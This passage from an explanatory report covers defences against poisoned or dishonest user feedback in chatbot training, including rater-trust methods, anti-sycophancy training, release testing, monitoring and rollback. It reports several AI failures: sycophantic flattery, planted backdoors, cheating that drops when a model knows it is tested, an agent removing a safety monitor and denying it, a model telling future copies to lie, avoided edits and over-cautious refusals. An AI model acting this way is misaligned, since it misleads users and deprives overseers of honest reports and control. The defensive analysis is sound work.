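A rater who lies about only one subject would keep almost full trust. Suppose honest raters choose the better answer 73% of the time, as the formula predicts when that answer scores one point higher. A rater who reverses 5% of their choices, all on one subject, would still choose the better answer about 71% of the time. Fitting the formula to those choices gives a trust value of about 0.89, compared with 1 for an honest rater. Separate trust values for each subject would help, but few users rate enough answers on any one subject for those values to be reliable.

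The method also needs reliable raters to outnumber liars. If every reward and trust value changed sign, the formula would give the same probabilities, so the ratings alone can't show which raters are lying. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in everyone, so the first training step works as a majority vote. All 200 runs learned the right preferences with three reliable raters and one liar, but none did with one reliable rater and three liars.

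According to Hosseini and colleagues, two methods for language models, RE‑PO and RGPO, also estimate how reliable each annotator is and adjust the training to match. Any such method requires a record of which ratings came from the same person, and an attacker with many accounts can still outvote honest users.

Another approach is to remove the reason to lie. Suppose five reviewers want answers of 100, 120, 150, 200 and 400 words, and the company uses the average, 194. The last reviewer can get exactly 400 by asking for 1,430. If the company uses the median instead, the result is 150 words whether that reviewer asks for 400 or 1,430, so exaggerating gains nothing. The drawback is that the median also ignores how far the last reviewer's honest preference is from the others'.

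*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea of strategyproofness to preference data. A training method is strategyproof if no reviewer can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other reviewers do. A weaker version allows each reviewer at most a small gain from lying. The analysis assumes that the reviewers are representative of the people the model will serve.

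Both assumptions fit ordinary reviewers much better than attackers. An attacker who opens twelve accounts makes the reviewers unrepresentative. A rule that rewards people for reporting what they want would not stop someone who wants a chatbot to spread a falsehood, because that person gains nothing by hiding the preference. The rule would help more with a reviewer who exaggerates to get a preferred style or political tone.

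### When a sincere minority looks like an attack

If 80 people compare two answers, and 60 choose one and 20 choose the other, the 60 could be lying, the 20 could be lying, or all 80 could be honest and disagree. The counts are the same in each case, so no calculation that uses only these comparisons can show which case is true.

Discounting raters who disagree with the majority is most harmful when the minority is right. If most users believe a common myth about a medicine, the few pharmacists who mark down answers that repeat it will look like unreliable raters. A filter that compares labels would remove their ratings, and a system that learns how much to trust each rater could reduce their influence on other questions too. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's ratings makes sense only when everyone shares the same goal, and that otherwise the method could override legitimate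 minority views. A filter like the one in *SAFER* could similarly remove ratings from people who sincerely think a model refuses too many requests, because they would often prefer the answer that scores lower for safety.

A developer can look for evidence outside the ratings, such as accounts opened on the same day or dozens of nearly identical prompts. This detects coordination without penalising unusual opinions. But honest people also coordinate. A patients' group might ask its members to correct a chatbot's outdated description of their illness, and their burst of ratings would look much like an attack.

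A developer can settle questions of fact by asking a specialist to check the claim, without judging anyone's motives. Checking every rating this way would be too expensive, but a company could reserve it for subjects where a sudden change in ratings would alter the model's answers. For questions of taste, the assistant can store each user's preference as a note without changing the weights that all users share.

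The developer could also ignore all feedback on a disputed question. In the worked example, that would leave the falsehood at its original 5%, instead of the 32% that the attack would produce. But it would give attackers a way to block corrections. If the model already gave a false answer most of the time, a few dozen dishonest ratings could make the question look disputed and keep the error in place.

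### Using checks and written rules instead of ratings

False ratings can't affect a training stage that doesn't use ratings. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for example by running a test suite on the model's code or comparing a calculation with the known result. Sanderson and colleagues excluded one common method of this kind from their attack experiments because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data when one organisation runs the training.

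Verifiable rewards work well for mathematics and much of programming, but no program can check whether advice to a grieving person was kind. Even in programming, code that skips a security check may pass every test, so verifiable rewards would not necessarily remove the insecure habits that users planted in the rating experiments. An attacker could still poison the fine-tuning examples or tamper with the tests. Verifiable rewards do not prevent sycophancy either. The training stage that used them produced OLMo 3's largest later increase in agreement with users' opinions.

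For answers that a program can't check, a developer can write down principles and have a language model judge which answer follows them better. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. An outsider can't change the principles by pressing a thumbs-down button. But the developer's mistakes and biases affect every judgment, and there are fewer user opinions to correct them.

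The judge may also share the chatbot's weaknesses. If the user falsely claims to be an expert, a judge that reads the claim may give higher marks to an answer that agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that publicly available reward models sometimes favoured agreement with a mistaken user. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the judge reliable reference material, or by removing the user's claims where the question makes sense without them.

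Another option is to keep users' feedback but have a model weigh it against other evidence. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with small agents that worked on files. After each task, a simulated user gave one score and one written comment. The agent then retried the task seven times, each time in a separate copy of the files. A frozen copy of the original model used the task, the files, the first attempt and the feedback to write a marking scheme. It then marked the new attempts against the scheme without seeing the feedback again, and the agent learned from those marks.

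The researchers replaced some of the comments with misleading ones and trained a small Gemma model on 320 tasks. They then tested it on 200 new AI research tasks, scored out of 100.

| Training | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.30 |
| Marking scheme written without any user feedback | 28.23 |
| Honest scores, misleading comments on 80% of tasks | 28.95 |
| Honest scores, no comments | 29.10 |

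The agent still improved when most comments were misleading, but it did barely better than one that ignored users. With honest feedback, the score had already reached 32.56 after 300 tasks. False comments therefore removed most of the benefit of listening to users, but the agent still benefited from practice and from marking its own work.

The numerical scores were never falsified, and the model could see them when it wrote the marking scheme. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training would resist false ratings, which are the main concern with a thumbs-up button. The model could also check many comments against the files. In one case, a comment called for a written report instead of a spreadsheet and replaced a figure of 7.8% with an invented 12.5%, but the model included neither change in the marking scheme. In another, the task ranked the highest average first, a comment said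 to reverse the order, and the model followed the comment in one item of the marking scheme.

The misleading comments were also wrong in many unrelated ways, so their effects would partly cancel out. The effects would add up if a determined attacker repeated the same falsehood.

### Training against sycophancy

Honest raters can also make a model sycophantic by rewarding agreement, and defences against dishonest raters don't prevent this. To reduce sycophancy, a developer has to change what training rewards. One way is to take questions with known answers, add objections from a simulated user, and reward the model for finishing with the right answer. This method needs no human ratings, so nobody can corrupt it by rating dishonestly.

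The share of false objections in the training data strongly affects what a model learns. If 90% are false, the model can score 90% by never changing its answer, and training may teach it little else. If half are false, always keeping its answer and always changing it both score 50%, so the model can do better only by learning to tell valid objections from false ones. The share may also teach the model how often users are right, so the developer would ideally adjust it towards the share found among real users' objections.

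A developer can also subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot agrees with a mistaken user. In the worked example, the false answer led by 1.1 points, and training multiplied its odds by nine. If agreeing with a mistaken user had the same lead, a 1.1-point penalty would cancel the increase. But the developer has to know that the user is mistaken, because a penalty on all agreement would also cancel a one-point lead for agreeing with a user who was right.

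A remedy for sycophancy can easily go too far, as in the earlier experiments where models began to refuse reasonable requests or accept fewer corrections from credible sources. Developers should therefore measure how often a model accepts valid corrections as well as how often it resists false ones.

Questions with known answers also leave out much of the behaviour that made GPT‑4o's update a problem. There is no answer key for how warmly a chatbot should praise a business plan, or when it should question someone's anger at a relative. Developers still need human judgment in such cases, and the person receiving the praise may not be the best judge. Independent reviewers who see the whole conversation could be less biased, although they may know less about what the user needed.

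The order of training matters too. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, preference training on clean data suppressed a backdoor from an earlier stage. Training on ratings that favour agreement could similarly weaken a model's earlier training to resist false objections. A developer who uses both could put the training against false objections last or mix its examples into the training on ratings.

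Reducing sycophancy would give only limited protection against deliberate poisoning. It might help with methods that learn from users' replies, because a model that gives in less easily to false objections would add fewer errors to its training. But an attacker who uses ratings only needs the model to write the false statement some of the time, and even a model that isn't sycophantic can do that on request.

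## What can developers do before release and in operation?

Some false feedback will get past any defence used in training, so a developer also needs to test the finished model and be able to undo a bad release. Tests and monitoring work fairly well for catching faults that appear in many conversations, such as flattery, but much less well for catching a single planted claim, because it may only show up when someone asks about that subject.

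### Looking for a planted claim

A general benchmark gives one average over many subjects. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the old model gets 88% right, and false feedback has corrupted the answer to one of them. The score falls by 0.1 points. With a different set of 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move the score by about a full point:

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010

A developer who looks only at the average score will see nothing unusual, and most benchmarks won't include a question on the attacked subject anyway.

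Comparing the new model with the previous version answer by answer can reveal changes that an average score hides. If 20 answers got worse and 20 got better, the average stays the same, but the developer can still read the 20 that got worse. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the developer should ask each question several times before treating a difference as real.

Probes for planted facts ask directly about a suspicious claim, and the form of the question matters. In the experiments by Hilel and colleagues, the retrained model chose an invented fact 65% of the time in multiple-choice questions but rarely mentioned it in open answers. A probe should therefore put the claim to the model and ask whether it is true. Open questions need many more attempts. If the claim appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n answers is:

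1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer who checks 20 answers would have a 97% chance of seeing the false claim if it appears in 16% of the chatbot's open answers, as it did when the researchers used 5,000 false examples. If the claim appeared in 1% of answers, that chance would fall to 18%, and the developer would need to check about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

The developer also has to know which claims to ask about. An attacker who uses ratings has to approve the false statement, so the developer could collect the factual statements that users approved and calculate how much more probable each one is under the new model than under the old one. Useful corrections would also become more probable, so staff would have to check the statements whose probability rose most.

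Developers can find insecure code with an automatic scanner, which can check thousands of programs the model has written for known flaws. Backdoors are harder to find because they have no effect on ordinary questions. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it or search the training records for unusual words that recur.

### Testing for too much agreement

A developer can test whether a model gives in too easily by asking questions with known answers, objecting to the replies, and repeating or strengthening the objections over several turns. Some objections should be valid, so that the test also measures whether the model fails to correct real mistakes.

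Small tests can't reliably detect small changes. Suppose the old model drops 5% of its right answers and the new one drops 7%. If each model gets a separate set of questions, a developer needs about 2,200 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 430 per model are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. Giving both models the same questions usually lowers these numbers.

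Flattery needs a different test, because there is no correct amount of praise for a business plan. A developer can submit the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the assessments. If the plan gets much more praise when it is presented as the user's own, the model is responding to who supposedly wrote it.

Expert testers can also notice faults that nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's did with GPT‑4o. A trial with a small group of users produces more varied conversations, but their ratings mostly show what they liked. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Trained reviewers could supply some of that detail by reading a sample of the conversations and judging whether the model was right to agree. Even so, a trial with 100,000 users will probably miss a subject that only one user in a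 million asks about.

### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

Before the GPT‑4o incident, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (false statements presented as fact), but used those results more to track progress than to block releases. In May 2025, the company promised to consider blocking releases over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when the evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even when the A/B results looked good.

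This addresses the decision to trust users' reactions over the testers' unease. But outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company keeps the promise, because they may never learn of a cancelled release.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try a model before release and comment on it directly. Volunteers may not be typical users, but they can explain a problem in a written comment, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

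In 2025, OpenAI promised to get better at measuring how well models follow the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants them to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of this.

In September 2026, OpenAI also introduced a framework for reporting unwanted model behaviour sooner, even if it has not explained or fixed the problem. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed at the same time, including one in which a model made up a citation and another in which a model told future instances of itself to lie. Such reports would give users earlier warning of another update like GPT‑4o's, but only after the fault had appeared. We can't tell from them whether a tester's doubts would now stop a release.

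### Results in the 2026 system cards

Companies publish system cards, technical reports on how they built and tested a model. Anthropic's cards include a test of how often a model pushes back on a false premise. The figures below are from cards published by April 2026, as reported in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, and *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

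| Model | Pushed back on false premises |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% |

Even the best of these models let a fifth of the false premises pass. The difference between the two Opus models is too small to interpret unless we know how many questions were asked. With 500 questions, for instance, chance would typically move each score by almost two points.

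Mythos Preview also scored 95.4% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. That is a failure rate of about one in 20, compared with one in five on another honesty test, so such figures depend heavily on the test.

Newer cards describe further progress and some setbacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. This looks like a mild case of the overcorrection researchers have seen when training or instructing models to resist users. The comparison also doesn't show how sycophantic Sonnet 5 still is.

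Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn conversations, the model handled harmful requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled those about surveillance and influence operations worse. Anthropic released the model anyway, so a decline on one test does not automatically block a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports mixed safety results compared with the previous model.

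Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing versions of the same model. OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.2 gave incorrect information in up to 5.8% of responses with web browsing and 10.9% without it. Those figures can't be compared with Anthropic's false-premise scores, because a model that is usually accurate can still go along with a user's mistake. To compare Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, researchers have to give them the same questions and objections and mark the replies by the same criteria. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examines how transparent and verifiable the system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, but doesn't retest the models.

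A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity during its automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such signs were linked to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

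Telling a model that a task is part of a benchmark can greatly reduce how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment with one task, in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without this statement in the prompt and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

Neither post measured sycophancy, which may depend less on whether a model detects a test. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models that only a private grader would see their replies, the models followed users' false claims almost as much as before. But their study used earlier models, so developers should repeat the comparison with new ones.

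### When pleasing the user conflicts with the truth

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. By default, a model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a side, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the model should not take one based on what it thinks they want to hear. For example, it can write a speech supporting a policy when asked, but it should still answer questions about the policy objectively if the user merely seems to like it.

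Often the facts are clear but the decision belongs to the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns models both against optimising for "immediate approval" and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the choice to them. For example, it can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but should not act as if the user had already decided against sending it.

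日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes another example, in which a user who had asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait before deciding. Ordering the cake immediately or refusing outright would break the guidance.

Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The cake example is fairly easy because the user had already stated the conflicting wish. A user who is proud of a weak business plan usually hasn't told the model about any such conflict.

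Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. The February 2025 version already called for a "firm sounding board" that would not just give praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, but OpenAI released the flattering GPT‑4o update two months later. The company acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new version either. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

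The guidance may be more useful in testing. Reviewers can grade answers against it regardless of whether users liked them, which gives developers a measure without the bias in users' ratings.

### Watching ratings and answers after release

Once a model is in use, a developer can look for bursts of ratings on one subject. Suppose a subject normally gets two ratings a week. By chance, it would get nine or more in only about 0.02% of weeks, so the 60 false comparisons in the earlier example would be obvious if they arrived together. But a company watching a million such subjects would see about 240 reach nine in an ordinary week. It would have to raise the threshold above nine or find an inexpensive way to check the flagged subjects.

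A patient attacker could spread the 60 false ratings over a year. No single week would look strange, but the yearly total would be about 164 instead of 104, and a total of that size typically varies by only about 10 by chance. Developers should therefore check long periods as well as short ones. If a company retrains every few hours, though, the model will have learned from most of the false ratings before the yearly total looks suspicious.

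Some bursts of ratings will be honest, so when an alarm goes off, the company can hold the ratings back from training until someone has checked the claim. This does less damage than deleting them automatically.

There is little public evidence about how well searching for coordinated ratings works in chatbot training. In simulations of rigged votes on Chatbot Arena, similar methods caught crude attackers but often missed careful ones. Neither OpenAI's account of the GPT‑4o update nor Jackson and colleagues' account of Cursor's training describes such a search. Cursor's monitoring did catch Composer avoiding difficult edits, but that habit changed an average taken over all users.

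Developers can monitor the answers too. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to an extract posted in May 2026 by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude maintained its positions when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, so developers need figures for each topic to see where the problem is worst. The classifier can make mistakes, so people should check a sample of its decisions.

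### Undoing a bad update

A developer can respond to a faulty model by changing its system prompt, going back to an older version, or retraining it.

| Response | What changes | Speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | The instructions given to the model | Can take effect within hours | The fault remains in the weights |
| Rollback | Which saved version users get | About 24 hours for GPT‑4o | The older version may have the same fault |
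| Retraining | The weights | About five hours for one of Cursor's regular cycles, and potentially much longer for a full retraining | The developer has to identify the bad feedback |

OpenAI's first response to the GPT‑4o problem was a new system prompt. This approach suits a general habit such as flattery, because a single instruction can apply to every conversation. To suppress a planted claim, the developer would have to know the claim and write a correction. An instruction can also go too far, as when warnings against deferring to users made models less responsive to reliable sources.

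A rollback works only if the older version is clean. If a system releases a new version every five hours and a planted claim goes unnoticed for 30 days, 144 versions may contain it. Going back that far would also discard a month of improvements. The developer would do better to retrain from the last clean version without the suspect feedback, which requires a record of the feedback used for each version. Training the poisoned model further might be quicker but is riskier, because it may deactivate a backdoor without removing it, as in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues.

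Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a fault can reach. If OpenAI had limited the GPT‑4o update to 5% of its 500 million weekly users until it recognised the problem, about 25 million people would have received it, and they would still have provided plenty of evidence of flattery.

The GPT‑4o incident is good evidence that a rollback can remove a fault introduced by an update. It doesn't show how much the temporary prompt helped, because OpenAI published no measurements of the model's behaviour before and after the prompt changed.

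### Protecting stored memories

A poisoned memory is easier to remove than the effects of poisoned training, because the developer or user can delete it without changing the model's weights. But it is hard to notice. Microsoft lists four protections for its assistants: filtering known attack patterns, separating users' instructions from outside content, letting users control the assistant's saved memories, and monitoring for new attacks. Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts each protection stops.

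Separating instructions from outside content should help when an instruction is hidden in a web page or document. It is less useful against the marketing links described earlier, which put the instruction in the user's own message. For these, an assistant could ask the user to confirm before it saves anything from a message that a link filled in.

Microsoft also gives security teams searches that find suspicious links in email and workplace messages and identify who clicked them. The searches look for words associated with memory or trust, so a company could evade them by rewording its prompt. They cover up to 30 days of data, but a stored note may last much longer. A match shows that somebody received or clicked a link, but only the user's saved memories can show whether the assistant stored the claim.

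Microsoft advises users to review those memories and delete any they don't recognise. That is sensible, but few people will remember what they asked an assistant to store months ago. Showing the date and source of each memory would make suspicious ones much easier to spot.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's revised Model Spec states that a model should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference or use a memory just because it is available. The model should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and claim to have saved or deleted something only if it knows that it has. Distinguishing statements from inferences wouldn't expose a planted marketing note, because the note would appear to be something the user said.

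Users can also ask an assistant why it recommended a product, as Microsoft suggests. A model should answer accurately under the Model Spec. The reply may expose a planted note, but checking the stored memories is more reliable because a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

### Checking a claim before acting on it

An agent that can spend money needs a way to verify claims that would change what it does. The revised Model Spec describes an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks the user before paying one with new bank details. The check works because the confirmation comes from the user. If the agent asked the sender of the invoice instead, a fraudster could confirm the false details.

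Developers can decide which claims to check by comparing the likely loss with the cost of checking:

chance that the claim is false × loss if it is false > cost of the check

If one in 200 changes of bank details is fraudulent, paying a $10,000 invoice without checking has an expected loss of $50, so it is worth making a $5 phone call to confirm the change. The same call would cost more than the loss from a false claim that gets someone a $3 snack. But attackers can make many small requests, as happened with the newspaper's vending machine, so the agent also needs a limit on its total losses.

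The agent must also know who is allowed to waive a rule. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI now lets users override its rule on controlling side effects, which previously nobody could override in a conversation. He regrets the change, but cites an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. Either way, someone who convinces an agent that they are the user could waive the rule, so developers should confirm identities through the account system rather than have the agent infer them from the conversation.

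The best public evidence for checking before acting comes from Project Vend, where Anthropic considered mandatory checks of prices and delivery times among its most effective changes. Anthropic made several other changes in the same period, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A fair test would give the same agent the same forged documents with and without a required check. It would also include genuine documents to measure how much the check delays legitimate business.
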